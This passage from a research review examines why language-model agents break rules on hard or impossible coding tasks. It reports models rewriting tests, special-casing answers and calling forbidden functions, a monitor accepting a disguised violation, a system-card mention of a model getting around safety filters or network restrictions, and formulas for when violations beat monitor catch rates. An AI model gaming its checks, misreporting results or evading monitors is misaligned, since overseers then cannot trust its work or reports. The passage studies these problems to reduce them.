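The protections barely changed the share of tasks the agents completed, which went from 83.2% to 82.8%. The grader recomputed the results on hidden data, so by this measure the exploits gained the agents almost nothing. Many violations in this benchmark therefore seem to have happened where q − p was close to zero. This weakens the idea that models respond to the gain, at least if the gain means extra reward rather than saved effort.

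Roth and colleagues tried to raise the stakes by promising rewards and punishments, and then by telling models they would be replaced if they lost. Neither prompt changed hacking much, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro hacked less under higher stakes. Pressure from prompts therefore doesn't seem to affect models the way harder tasks do. Roth and colleagues did not vary task difficulty when they tested prompts that forbade hacking.

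Prasad and colleagues combined a rule with different data sizes, but they report the two effects separately. Half of their runs included the rule, which banned shortcuts that would make the public score misleading. It cut the average hack rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, which could be chance. The researchers also asked four of the agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. Among runs that logged at least one experiment, this made almost no difference to the hack rate (56.3% compared with 55.6%).

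Bans on specific actions may work better. In a preliminary test, Prasad and colleagues used PostTrainBench, which asks an agent to train a small language model to do well on a chosen test. Its prompt forbids training on the test data, among other things. With these rules, none of four runs cheated. When the researchers removed four of the rules, four of five runs did. The runs differed in length and in the model being trained, but the agents had no more time without the rules than with them. The agents apparently cheated because the prompt no longer forbade it.

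Models can also violate rules less often when they have an honest way to stop. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models this option in three settings with no legitimate way to pass, including the altered LiveCodeBench problems. In another setting, models had to summarize several articles, but one article's file was empty. When told they could skip an impossible task, Grok 4 invented a summary in 7% of runs, and every other model did so in fewer than 3%. The option worked less well on the coding problems. Across the three settings, it sharply reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but the other models gamed about as often as before or slightly more.

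## Why a failing model turns to a violation

Models could break more rules on harder tasks for either of two reasons. A model may simply pass in whatever way takes the least effort, and passing honestly takes more effort on a harder task. Alternatively, repeated failure may build up an internal state that resembles pressure or desperation in a person, and that state may make a violation more likely. The difference matters for curricula because a grader that no violation can fool should solve the problem if effort is the reason, but if the internal state is the reason, training on hard tasks might make a model more prone to violations even when none of them earns a reward.

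### The cheaper route

Suppose an honest attempt at the date bug takes 10 steps and passes with probability p. A model that keeps trying until it passes needs 10/p steps on average, which is 20 steps at a pass rate of 50% and 500 steps at 2%. Rewriting the test takes perhaps two steps and works nine times in ten, so it costs about 2.2 steps at either difficulty. The violation is cheaper even on the easier task. Models usually don't cheat on easy tasks, though, so something must hold them back. If that reluctance is worth k steps, the model cheats when

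2.2 + k < 10/p

With k = 100, the model switches to rewriting the test once p falls below 9.8%. This is only an illustration, but it shows that violations can rise with difficulty without any build-up of pressure.

The same reasoning explains why violations often come late. A model rarely knows p in advance, so it has to estimate it from its own failures. After n failures and no successes, a standard estimate is 1/(n + 2), which drops below 9.8% at the ninth failure. A model that fails nine times and then cheats therefore fits both explanations.

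Some of the evidence from models that have finished training supports the idea that they violate constraints because the honest route takes more effort. In Thaman's benchmark, the violation rate roughly doubled along with the length of the honest route. Models also seem to have hacked more in two-guess Wordle, which left almost no time for failures to accumulate. However, prompts that raised the stakes barely changed hacking, although a model that weighs effort against benefit should respond to them.

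Wu and Tang also argue that their models went back to rewriting tests during training because it earned the same reward with less effort. Their reward gave 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more for passing every test, so code that compiled but failed one test earned no more than code that failed them all. The tests were run only to compute the reward. The models therefore saw no test results while writing code, and could not experience repeated failures within an attempt. Both models still tried to rewrite the tests from the first training step.

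But GRPO would have reinforced the successful rewrites even if the model never chose between routes in any single attempt, so these runs are better evidence about how training spreads a violation than about why a model tries one.

### Finding and steering an internal state

To test the second explanation, researchers have to measure an internal state and then change it. As a language model processes text, each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, in which many concepts seem to correspond to directions. To find the direction for a concept, they record the activations h on texts that express it and on similar texts that do not, and subtract the averages:

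v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

They then scale v to a length of 1. The product h · v measures how far the activations h on any new text extend in the direction of v. Researchers often state it as a percentage of ‖h‖, the length of h.

A high score before a violation shows only that the two go together. To find out whether the state has any influence, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of v to the activations of one layer while the model writes:

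h′ = h + α‖h‖v

With α = 0.25, they add a quarter of the activation size in the chosen direction. A negative α subtracts.

Wu and Tang used the first half of this method on their two models. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about coding, for each of three concepts: taking a shortcut, deceiving, and knowing that someone will check the answer. The shortcut direction tracked hacking most closely. A random hacking attempt has a higher shortcut score than a random non-hacking attempt 97% of the time. For control directions such as formality, the figure is between 51% and 57%. The shortcut score stayed flat in training runs where the models could not edit the tests, although they presumably still failed many of the problems.

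Wu and Tang conclude that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking. That fits the cost explanation, but a high score may only reflect that the model is taking a shortcut. They did not look for a direction related to failure or distress, so their results can't rule out the second explanation.

In April 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team published a study of emotion concepts in a language model. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), who borrowed its method in *Breaking Bad*, report that the team showed that a direction for desperation causally increases reward hacking, and that the resulting hacks sometimes leave no trace of emotion in the transcript. According to 1a3orn, the study also showed that desperation becomes active during long tasks that seem impossible, as tests fail repeatedly.

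### A direction for a task going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues wanted to find an activation direction that represented a task going badly, without using examples of cheating. They had three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, write short stories on 50 topics, such as reviving a sourdough starter or tracking down a memory leak. In each story, the work either advanced or kept failing. The prompt banned emotional language and any statement of how the work was going. The team subtracted the average activations on the advancing stories from those on the failing ones and called the result "task badness".

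As a check, the models read a failed test report followed by a sentence saying that the fix had failed for the Nth time and that the tests had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with N and levelled off after about 10 failures. It did not rise with M, so it was tracking failures and not just large numbers.

They then examined runs in which Qwen worked on a software task from *ImpossibleBench* whose tests contradicted each other. The instructions forbade changing the tests. In 48 runs that broke this rule, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of activation size over the ten turns before the model first edited a test file. In 48 runs that followed it, task badness rose by only 0.2 percentage points over the matching turns. The two groups diverged about five turns before the edit.

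After the edit, task badness peaked at 6.5% and then fell to 0.8% by the end of the run, close to its level in runs on a solvable version of the task. In the runs without a violation, it was still 5.6% at the end. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues worry that if a violation both ends the pressure and earns a reward, reinforcement learning on hard or impossible tasks could strengthen a model's tendency to respond to pressure with a violation. They did not train any models to test this.

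No particular level of task badness triggered a violation. In 73% of the runs without a violation, task badness at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. The rise in task badness within a run was more informative. In a randomly chosen pair of one cheating run and one non-cheating run, the cheating run shows the larger rise 77% of the time. This is well above chance, but a monitor that relied on the rise would make many mistakes.

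### What steering changed

Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs on an impossible task. Subtracting task badness reduced the rate to 83% at α = −0.125 and 39% at −0.25. On a second task, Qwen normally cheated in 41% of runs, and adding task badness raised the rate to 75% at α = +0.125 and 87% at +0.25. The team also subtracted other directions on the first task, all at α = −0.25.

| Direction subtracted | Violation rate |
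|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random direction | about 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Impossible task | 80% |
| Hard task with steady progress | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

Subtracting nostalgia lowered the rate by 14 points, so part of every reduction in the table probably comes from disturbing the model in a way that has little to do with failure. Subtracting task badness lowered the rate about four times as much.

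These results fit poorly with the simple form of the cost explanation. At steering strengths up to 0.25 in either direction, Qwen always recognized that the tests were impossible to satisfy. Its chance of honest success stayed at zero and the violation stayed just as easy, yet its violation rate changed a great deal. When steering lowered task badness, Qwen kept submitting honest fixes for longer, often until it ran out of submissions. Among runs that did cheat, the median first edit to a test came at turn 62 instead of turn 45. Subtracting the direction for an impossible task also had hardly more effect than subtracting the one for nostalgia, though a model that acts on its estimate of the odds should respond most to the impossible-task direction.

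The formula above could still explain the effect of steering if steering changed k, the model's reluctance to cheat, but not its estimate of p. Repeated failure would then both lower the model's estimate of p and weaken its reluctance. After 23 failures on a hard programming problem, GPT-OSS reasoned that it had to produce a solution but couldn't, and so might cheat by calling a forbidden function that returned the answer. This example could support either effect.

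Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues split task badness into two parts to find out whether the state is closer to an emotion or to a judgement about the task. One part is a mixture of 53 emotion directions, with desperate, overwhelmed, ashamed and frustrated among the closest matches. The other is the remainder, which overlaps with the direction for an impossible task. Subtracting the emotional part cut cheating to 33%, and subtracting the remainder cut it to 70%. They scaled both parts to full length first, which favours the emotional part. That part makes up 34% of the direction's squared length and so about 58% of its length, and steering with the whole direction pushes on it with only that fraction of the strength.

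### Limits of the steering results

Stronger steering lowered the violation rate on the first task further, to 10% at α = −0.375 and zero at −0.5, but the model also largely stopped noticing that it was failing. In 13 of 20 runs at −0.5, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after a message that it had failed. Among runs without a violation, the share of replies to a rejection that pointed out the contradiction in the tests fell from 99% at −0.25 to 54% at −0.375 and 10% at −0.5. Scores on a set of school maths problems also dropped by 5.8 points at −0.5. The lowest violation rate that the model reached with its judgement intact was therefore 39%.

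Before a violation, task badness naturally rose by 2.3% of activation size, far less than the 12.5% added by even the weakest steering on Qwen. That steering raised the violation rate on the second task by 34 points, so a natural rise would add only about 6 points if the effect is proportional to the strength. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues agree that natural variation along this direction probably accounts for only part of ordinary hacking, but they add that steering a single layer likely understates the state's role.

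The results for the other models are weaker. The team gave GPT-OSS competitive programming problems that could be solved honestly and told it to solve them itself, but also gave it a function that returned the answer. Task badness was higher in runs that called the function than in runs that solved the problem, but it was just as high in runs that failed honestly. Subtracting task badness cut the violation rate from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not raise the rate. One of two random directions cut the rate further, to 1 run in 146, apparently because it made the model reason for much longer and solve more problems honestly. Under the rule the team had set in advance, the effect was not specific to task badness.

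Gemma behaved more like Qwen on *ImpossibleBench*. Its violation rate was 42% without steering, 56% with a little task badness added, and 20% with a moderate amount subtracted. Random directions of matched strength made no significant difference. Steering also had no significant effect on a second benchmark, CheatBench, in which Gemma wrote a business document for a reviewer who never accepted it, and each review gave the location of a competitor's version. Opening that file counted as cheating, but the instructions did not explicitly forbid it, so any constraint was only implied.

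Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that task badness drives only violations that the model recognizes as violations. If so, the internal state would matter more for stated rules than for implied ones. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the two benchmarks differ in other ways. Most runs that opened the competitor's file did so after at most one rejection, before failures could accumulate.

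None of these experiments varied the difficulty of the task. Each trajectory analysis used one or two tasks per model, most of them impossible. The link to difficulty is indirect, because harder tasks cause more failures and more failures raise task badness. If that is the mechanism, a hard task on which the model makes visible progress should produce fewer violations than a task with the same pass rate on which nothing works.

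### How people behave when they miss a goal

*Breaking Bad* opens by observing that people cheat when they fall short of a goal, citing *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004). In that study, 154 students made words from seven letters in seven one-minute rounds. One group only had to do their best. A second had a goal of nine words per round, and a third had the same goal plus $2 for each round in which they met it. The students then checked their own work and reported whether they had made nine words. The third group took their pay from an envelope of cash and were told to return the rest. The students believed that nobody could compare their reports with their workbooks, but the researchers could match the two using a unique set of letters in an extra final round.

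In the do-your-best group, 10.5% of students overstated their results at least once, compared with 22.7% of those with a goal and 30.2% of those with a goal and a payment. The difference between the two goal groups was not statistically significant.

The goal was hard, and students who had one met it in 13% of rounds without the payment and 24% with the payment. But the goal was the same in every round, so the experiment only compares having a goal with having none. It does not show whether harder goals cause more cheating.

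The students cheated most when they had nearly succeeded. When they had eight valid words, 48% of those in the paid group claimed to have nine. Students who reported some rounds honestly and overstated others had made an average of 5.0 words in the honest rounds and 7.5 in the overstated ones. Qwen showed almost the reverse pattern, with violations following a worsening run of failures.

Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted that people would be more likely to lie after narrowly missing a goal, because a small lie is easier to justify and a near miss is more painful to admit. The first reason probably doesn't apply to a model that rewrites a test, since the edit is the same however wrong the code is. The study supports the idea that an unmet goal can lead to cheating, but it is weak evidence about how cheating by models varies with difficulty.

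### Could training teach the state without rewarding violations?

1a3orn's argument about desperation is the strongest version of premise 4, that training on hard tasks makes the behaviour last. 1a3orn argues that training reinforces everything that went into a successful attempt, so a model could learn to cheat even if a secure grader never rewarded a violation. Suppose a model near the limit of its ability is inclined to cheat but happens to find the honest solution. The attempt passes, and the update strengthens the inclination to cheat along with the solution. On tasks that the model nearly always fails, most successes would come from attempts like this one.

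The evidence for the last step comes from *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, in which Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems, each with several tests, one of which was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the wrong one. It did so 28% of the time.

They then used another language model and manual checks to discard every answer that contained a special case, which left 146 honest solutions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the system prompt that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model wrote special cases significantly more often than before fine-tuning, although none of its training examples contained one. Nothing in the remaining prompt forbade special cases, so the constraint was implied.

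The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning texts, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it considered adding a condition to get around the wrong test, then wrote the correct function. The fine-tuned model learned to think about the tests more often, which sometimes led it to write a special case on new problems.

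Azarbal and colleagues also trained other models on the same solutions. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated at high rates before training, cheated less. Every model cheated more than a copy of it trained with the original prompt.

### The gap between the experiment and the argument

Azarbal and colleagues generated answers under one prompt and trained on them under another, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the model usually trains on its attempts under the prompt that produced them. When they left the system prompt in place to test the usual arrangement, the cheating rate went down. So the condition closest to 1a3orn's scenario gave the opposite result.

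Imitation also differs from GRPO in that it strengthens whatever the successful attempts contain. The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, so whatever all the attempts share gets no net reinforcement. GRPO therefore strengthens desperation on a hard task only if the successful attempts are more desperate than the failed ones.

The limited evidence suggests the reverse. In *Breaking Bad*, GPT-OSS's honest solutions had lower task badness than its honest failures. The comparison is imperfect because a run that succeeds early has had less time to accumulate failures, but it gives some reason to think GRPO with a secure grader would weaken the state.

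The experiment didn't involve difficulty or desperation either. The problems were as simple as finding the smallest of three numbers, and the interest in the tests came from a prompt, not from repeated failure. The model mostly passed on written reasoning, which may not behave like a state in the activations. Several readers asked for a version in which the model imitates only the answers, and Azarbal agreed that it would be informative. If cheating still rose, the cause would have to be something less visible than the written reasoning.

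Azarbal and colleagues say that their mechanism is "almost certainly not" the reason frontier models hack today. They warn more broadly that any training that makes a model think about cheating more often could increase cheating, however good the grader is. Hard tasks could do that, as the example from GPT-OSS suggests. A direct test would use a grader that catches every violation, train one copy of a model on tasks with a pass rate of about 2% and another on tasks with a pass rate of about 50%, and then give both copies new tasks with an open loophole. Neither Azarbal and colleagues nor Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues ran this comparison. 1a3orn is also less sure of the desperation argument than of another explanation in the same post, which is that training tasks never reward a model for giving up.

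### Desperation or resourcefulness

A reader of 1a3orn's post questioned whether desperation is the problem. The reader argued that an intelligent agent should try unusual approaches when normal ones fail, and that the fault lies in which approaches the model is willing to try. Another reader answered that this holds only when the problem is important enough to justify unusual measures, and that otherwise it is better to tell the user what has failed, what else might work and what the risks would be.

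1a3orn thinks desperation and resourcefulness feel different, at least in people. A desperate person searches for anything nearby that offers a way forward, loses sight of the purpose, and often regrets the result. A resourceful person steps back, asks whether the task makes sense, and may conclude that it is impossible. 1a3orn thinks that models that hack behave more like the desperate person.

The distinction matters for curricula because developers train on hard tasks partly to make models more resourceful. If those tasks teach both persistence and rule-breaking, easier tasks would reduce both. The steering results suggest that the two can be separated to some extent, since Qwen kept trying honest fixes for longer and cheated less when steered toward less task badness. But it did not become resourceful in 1a3orn's sense. It recognized that the tests contradicted each other, but often kept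 submitting fixes until it reached the limit.

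## Catching violations and rewarding honest reports of failure

Qwen may have kept submitting fixes to an impossible task because no other action would have counted as finishing it. A developer can catch more violations or give some reward to a model that stops and admits it is stuck. Either change affects how strongly a hard task pushes a model towards breaking a rule, without making the task easier.

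### How often the grader must catch violations

Suppose the grader catches a violation with probability c and then gives it no reward. A violating attempt earns the reward only if it passes and also escapes detection, which has probability q(1 − c). Violations therefore pay only when

q(1 − c) > p

which is the same as c < 1 − p/q. The table gives the catch rate at which a violation stops paying, for a grader bypass that works 95% of the time and for forbidden help worth δ = 2 on the ability scale.

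| Pass rate p | Break-even catch rate, bypass | Break-even catch rate, forbidden help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.50 | 47% | 43% |
| 0.27 | 72% | 63% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 85% |
| 0 (impossible) | 100% | none needed |

In the date project, a grader that catches half of all test edits removes the incentive to cheat when the model fixes the bug half the time, but leaves a large incentive when the model fixes it once in 50 attempts. The break-even rate depends on q/p, so for forbidden help it keeps rising as tasks get harder, even though the gain q − p shrinks on hard tasks. It levels off at about 86% because help worth δ = 2 multiplies the pass rate by at most 7.4.

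*ImpossibleBench* gives some idea of the catch rates developers can expect. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, read transcripts of agents that had passed impossible tasks, so every transcript contained a violation. The models caught 86% to 89% of the violations on programming contest problems. On software repairs from SWE-bench, which often involve several files, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. If q is 0.95, the best of these rates remove the incentive only on contest problems with a pass rate above about 10% and repairs with a pass rate above about 33%. A curriculum built around rare successes has pass rates below both figures. Newer monitors would presumably do better than these two models from 2025.

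An average catch rate can also hide a kind of violation that the monitor almost never catches. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, the agent had to make the web framework Django use a database setting's new name instead of its outdated one, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4, the monitor, accepted this justification. GRPO training would reinforce violations like this one but not those the monitor catches, so c would probably fall over time.

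False alarms also raise the break-even rate. If the monitor wrongly rejects a share f of honest successes, honest work earns only p(1 − f). With f = 10% and a pass rate of 50%, the break-even rate for the bypass rises from 47% to 53%.

A developer could instead subtract reward for violations that the grader catches. If the penalty is m, violations earn less on average than honest attempts when c exceeds (q − p)/(q + m). With m = 1, the break-even rate for the bypass at a pass rate of 2% falls from 98% to 48%, within reach of the monitors above. But each false alarm then penalizes an honest attempt by far more than the loss of its reward. Penalties also give the model a stronger reason to hide its violations. Baker and colleagues name this risk in the title of their paper.

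Developers can work on q as well as c, as Thaman did by moving the grader's files out of reach.

### What an honest report should earn

An outcome reward gives a model that says "I could not fix this" the same zero as a model that submits broken code. Suppose the developer gives an honest report of failure a reward of r, somewhere between 0 and 1. Reporting then beats violating when r > q(1 − c), or

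c > 1 − r/q

With r = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the grader must catch at least 89% of violations, slightly less than the 100% required for an impossible task without the reward. If a monitor catches 65%, r must be above 0.9 × 0.35, or about 0.32.

Rewarding reports of failure can also discourage honest attempts. If a model must choose between reporting and trying at the start, it gets more reward by reporting whenever the reward for a report, r, exceeds its chance of solving the task, p. With r at 0.32, it would give up on every task that it solves less than 32% of the time, including most of the tasks that developers buy to teach it something. But with a 65% catch rate and q = 0.9, violations already get more reward than honest work on those tasks. For a model that always takes the option with the highest expected reward, an r just above q(1 − c) would replace violations with reports without reducing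 honest attempts. Real models, though, often try honestly even when a violation would get more reward, and a high r could train them out of it.

Agents that can run the tests don't have to choose at the start. They can try first and report if they fail, which earns an average of

p + (1 − p)r

This is always more than r, so giving up at once is never the best choice. But the advantage of trying is p(1 − r), which gets very small on hard tasks. With r = 0.1, it is 0.45 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.018 at a pass rate of 2%. Even a slight reward for short attempts could cancel the advantage at 2%, and the difference would rarely show up in small groups.

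Another option is to reward reports of failure only on tasks that the developer knows to be impossible. A developer might make 10% of the tasks impossible and give full reward for reporting them as such. The model then has to distinguish these tasks from solvable ones. If the solvable tasks have a pass rate of 50% per try, five failures in a row mean a 78% chance that the task is impossible. If they have a pass rate of 2%, five failures raise the chance from 10% to only 11%. So in a hard curriculum, the model will have difficulty deciding when to stop unless it can find a contradiction in the task by reading it.

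### Training models to fail gracefully

Arora, Liu and colleagues tested such a reward in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (October 2026). Success earned 1, an error earned 0 and a safe fallback earned r. Depending on the task, the fallback was to decline to answer or to retreat to safety. None of the tasks had a rule about how to do the work, so the errors were wrong answers and lost games, not violations.

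They first found that ordinary training handles this reward badly. They trained a small neural network to find its way through mazes in at most 50 steps, with the option of going to a safe square that was always easy to reach. Within a few updates at r = 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO, a related algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, produced a network that went to the safe square every time. With RLOO, use of the safe square fell towards zero at r = 0.1, the network kept some successes but soon stopped improving at r = 0.2, and every value from 0.3 upwards led to collapse. RLOO learned something useful when r was below the network's current success rate, which matches the condition r > p for giving up.

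The collapse lasts because the signal that could reverse it almost disappears. Consider a model that reports failure in 98% of its attempts, succeeds in 1% and makes an error in 1%, with r = 0.4. Success pays two and a half times as much as a report, so the model would gain from trying harder. In a simple model with one adjustable score per outcome, the upward push on the score for success is

P(success) × (1 − average reward) = 0.01 × (1 − 0.402) ≈ 0.006

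The push is tiny because training has almost no successes to reinforce. Of the groups of 16 attempts, 72% would contain only reports of failure, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. Arora and colleagues prove more generally that as the probability of any one outcome approaches 1, the update shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the others.

Their method, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity:

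(1 − r) log P(success) + r log P(no error)

The logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so the push towards success stays large. In the example, the push is 0.594, about 100 times as strong as before. In practice, the algorithm divides a fixed amount of credit among the successes in a group, so a single success moves the model about as much as eight successes together.

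They then trained two small Qwen3 models on maths problems, varying r from 0 to 0.8. A sentence in the prompt told the model how cautious to be, from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. On AIME, a difficult maths competition, the most cautious setting cut the larger model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and its success rate by 3.1 percentage points. The success rate had been at most about 21%, so at the cautious setting the model declined to answer at least 73% of the problems.

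A reward of 0.8 for declining eliminated far fewer successes than the model's low solve rate would suggest, probably because the model learns a lot during an attempt about whether its reasoning is working. The condition r > p uses the pass rate before the attempt starts, so it overstates how readily a model will give up. The model often wrote why it was stopping, for example because it couldn't recall a technique or had found a mistake in its derivation. With RLOO and r = 0.4, however, the smaller model ended up declining every training problem.

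In the third test, a language model played Minesweeper, in which a player uncovers squares while avoiding hidden mines. Uncovering a mine counted as an error, and surviving to the end of the game without uncovering every safe square counted as a fallback. The table gives the results on 500 new puzzles.

| Method | r | Success | Error | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
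| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.50 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| RLOO | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Rewarding safe play lowered the error rate and also raised the success rate. Arora and colleagues suspect that the cautious model reached safer positions, from which it was easier to finish. Without the reward, errors became much more common late in the game. They attribute this to the incentive, because when success is unlikely, a safe move earns nothing but a gamble might still earn a reward. A coding agent that is running out of ideas faces a similar choice between reporting failure and rewriting the tests.

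Arora and colleagues did not train coding agents or use long tasks, so it is unclear how GracefulRL would work where a model can cheat. GracefulRL gives rare successes more weight than GRPO does, and a violation that gets past the grader counts as a success. In large groups, the part of the objective that rewards success pushes towards a rare violation in proportion to (q − p)/p. With q = 0.95, that push is about 52 times as strong at a pass rate p of 2% as at 50%, compared with about 7 times under GRPO. Rewarding honest reports works against this, but a developer who uses the method with a grader that misses some violations might still get more violations on hard tasks.

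### Strict instructions and a way to stop

*ImpossibleBench* tests how finished models behave when they have no honest way to pass and no new reward to learn from. It contains 349 software repairs and 103 contest problems, with tests altered by Claude Sonnet 4. For the repairs, the researchers discarded any altered test that the original fix or an empty change could pass. Agents could submit up to ten times and saw which tests failed. Their instructions stated the main constraint, a ban on changing the tests, and told them to stop if the tests were flawed.

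On repair tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and o3 in 49%, compared with an average of 38% for all the models tested. When the repair tasks had a single wrong expected value instead, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of them, but in only 2.9% of contest problems with the same kind of change.

The researchers found that models cheated more often on the impossible version of a repair when the original repair was easier. They suggest that a model needs to understand a complicated project even to cheat in it. A lower q could explain this result, as with the altered LiveCodeBench problems that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used, so it doesn't show that models try to cheat less on hard tasks.

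Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests, which accounted for more than 79% of their violations on the contradictory repairs. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. GPT-5, for example, once returned an object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory checks both passed. When the researchers made the tests read-only, honest performance held up and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated much less, but special-casing still worked. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero but somewhat lowered honest performance.

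When the prompt only asked for a correct function and banned changes to the tests, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated on more than 85% of the contest problems with contradictory tests. A stricter prompt told them to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests, and not to tailor the code to pass. This lowered the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The models had no tools for editing files here, so nearly all the cheating must have been tailored code, which the looser prompt banned only by implication. The drop therefore seems to come largely from stating that ban explicitly and telling the models what to do instead.

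The wording had less effect on the repairs. A looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. One likely reason is that the strict prompt told agents to stop, but the software around them required a fixed number of turns and sent them back to work with a list of failed tests. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, while the honest pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

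The researchers then gave agents a phrase that would immediately end the run and flag the task for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss in performance on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues similarly found that letting models decline impossible tasks helped with OpenAI and xAI models but not with others. An option to stop therefore helps only with models that are inclined to use it, which presumably depends on their training.

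### Newer models on impossible tasks

Anthropic tests new models on its own impossible coding tasks. Two secondhand accounts of its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each model, give the rates for three models from 2026. They are *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, and an article on the Claude Opus 4.7 card by the technology site All Things How.

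| Model | Cheating rate by default | Cheating rate with a prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

The default rates hardly differ, but the newer models respond much more strongly to a stated rule. Every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, so each could come from as few as 40 attempts. With that few attempts, chance could explain the prompt's effect on Opus 4.6 but not its larger effect on Opus 4.7. The prompt's effect was less consistent on impossible tasks that involve operating a graphical interface. It cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more with the prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

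These tasks differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, where Roth, Bercovich and Efroni found four newer models hacking 78% to 100% of the time, so comparing the two sets of rates can't show whether models have improved since 2025.

Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any previous model to leave flawed code unreported, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Its successor, Claude Opus 5, did less well on a related measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic's monitoring also caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, always to finish a user's task.

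### Training tasks that disagree about giving up

Even if models can learn to report failure, they often keep going. 1a3orn blames the training tasks, in an argument that doesn't depend on desperation. Suppose a model in training has tried every legitimate idea it has for a coding problem. It could tell the user it is stuck, but many training tasks have no real or simulated user and don't reward such a message, so training can only reinforce behaviours that involve continuing. After many such tasks, the model learns never to stop, and as it becomes more capable it finds smaller and smaller gaps in the grader.

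A developer could notice this and add tasks that reward giving up, such as a request to fix a bug in a project that doesn't exist. 1a3orn thinks this would teach the wrong lesson, because a model discovers a missing project within a few steps. If training has no tasks that prove impossible only after, say, ten million tokens of work, the model learns that reporting failure is rewarded early in a task but never later. Even a model that started out sensibly reporting failure on long tasks would lose the habit, because training never rewards it on those tasks.

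Besides reporting failure, a good engineer might ask for clarification, finish the work with a small change and say so, or advise against the whole idea. The many contractors and companies that build training tasks may disagree about which of these responses deserves a reward. 1a3orn compares this to training on human ratings, where raters with different tastes may have taught models to give vague answers that nobody strongly disliked. A model that can't tell which task builder's rules apply does best by ignoring the simulated user and working on the task.

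If a model can't tell tasks apart and only a share s of them reward an honest report of failure with r, a report earns s × r on average. If a fifth of the tasks give r = 0.5, that average is 0.1, so with q = 0.9 the grader must again catch at least 89% of violations to make reporting the better choice. If the model can recognize long tasks and none of them rewards a report, s is zero for those tasks, and a violation beats a report whenever the grader misses even a few violations.

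1a3orn admits to having "no direct evidence" that simulated users are sloppy or inconsistent, and infers it from the number of companies that sell training tasks. If people's requests resemble different kinds of training task, the argument would also explain why some say that models cheat them constantly while others never see it. But differences in how closely people check a model's work could produce the same pattern.

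The experiments that gave models a way to stop are consistent with the argument but don't test it. GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less when flagging the task ended the run, as we would expect if they had learned that stopping is usually not an option. Claude Opus 4.1 responded less, which could reflect different training tasks, but Anthropic and OpenAI also train their models differently in many other ways.

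Arora and colleagues provide some evidence that a habit of reporting failure can spread to new kinds of tasks. After training only on maths, their model also declined more unanswerable questions in subjects such as history and medicine when the prompt asked for caution. On a measure that combines the share of unanswerable questions it declined with the share of its refusals that were correct, its score rose from 0.472 at r = 0.2 to 0.677 at r = 0.8. An ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size scored 0.590. But these were all short questions, and the model was not later trained on long tasks that might weaken the habit, which is the step that matters most to 1a3orn.

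A direct test would give models long tasks that turn out to be impossible at different points and measure how often they report failure at each point. If 1a3orn's argument is right, reports should become rarer the later the model discovers the problem, even when the contradiction is equally plain. 1a3orn also suggests a test that only AI companies could allow, and expects that four to ten people with a fair sample of 10% to 20% of the tasks used in training could probably work out within a month or two why models misbehave.

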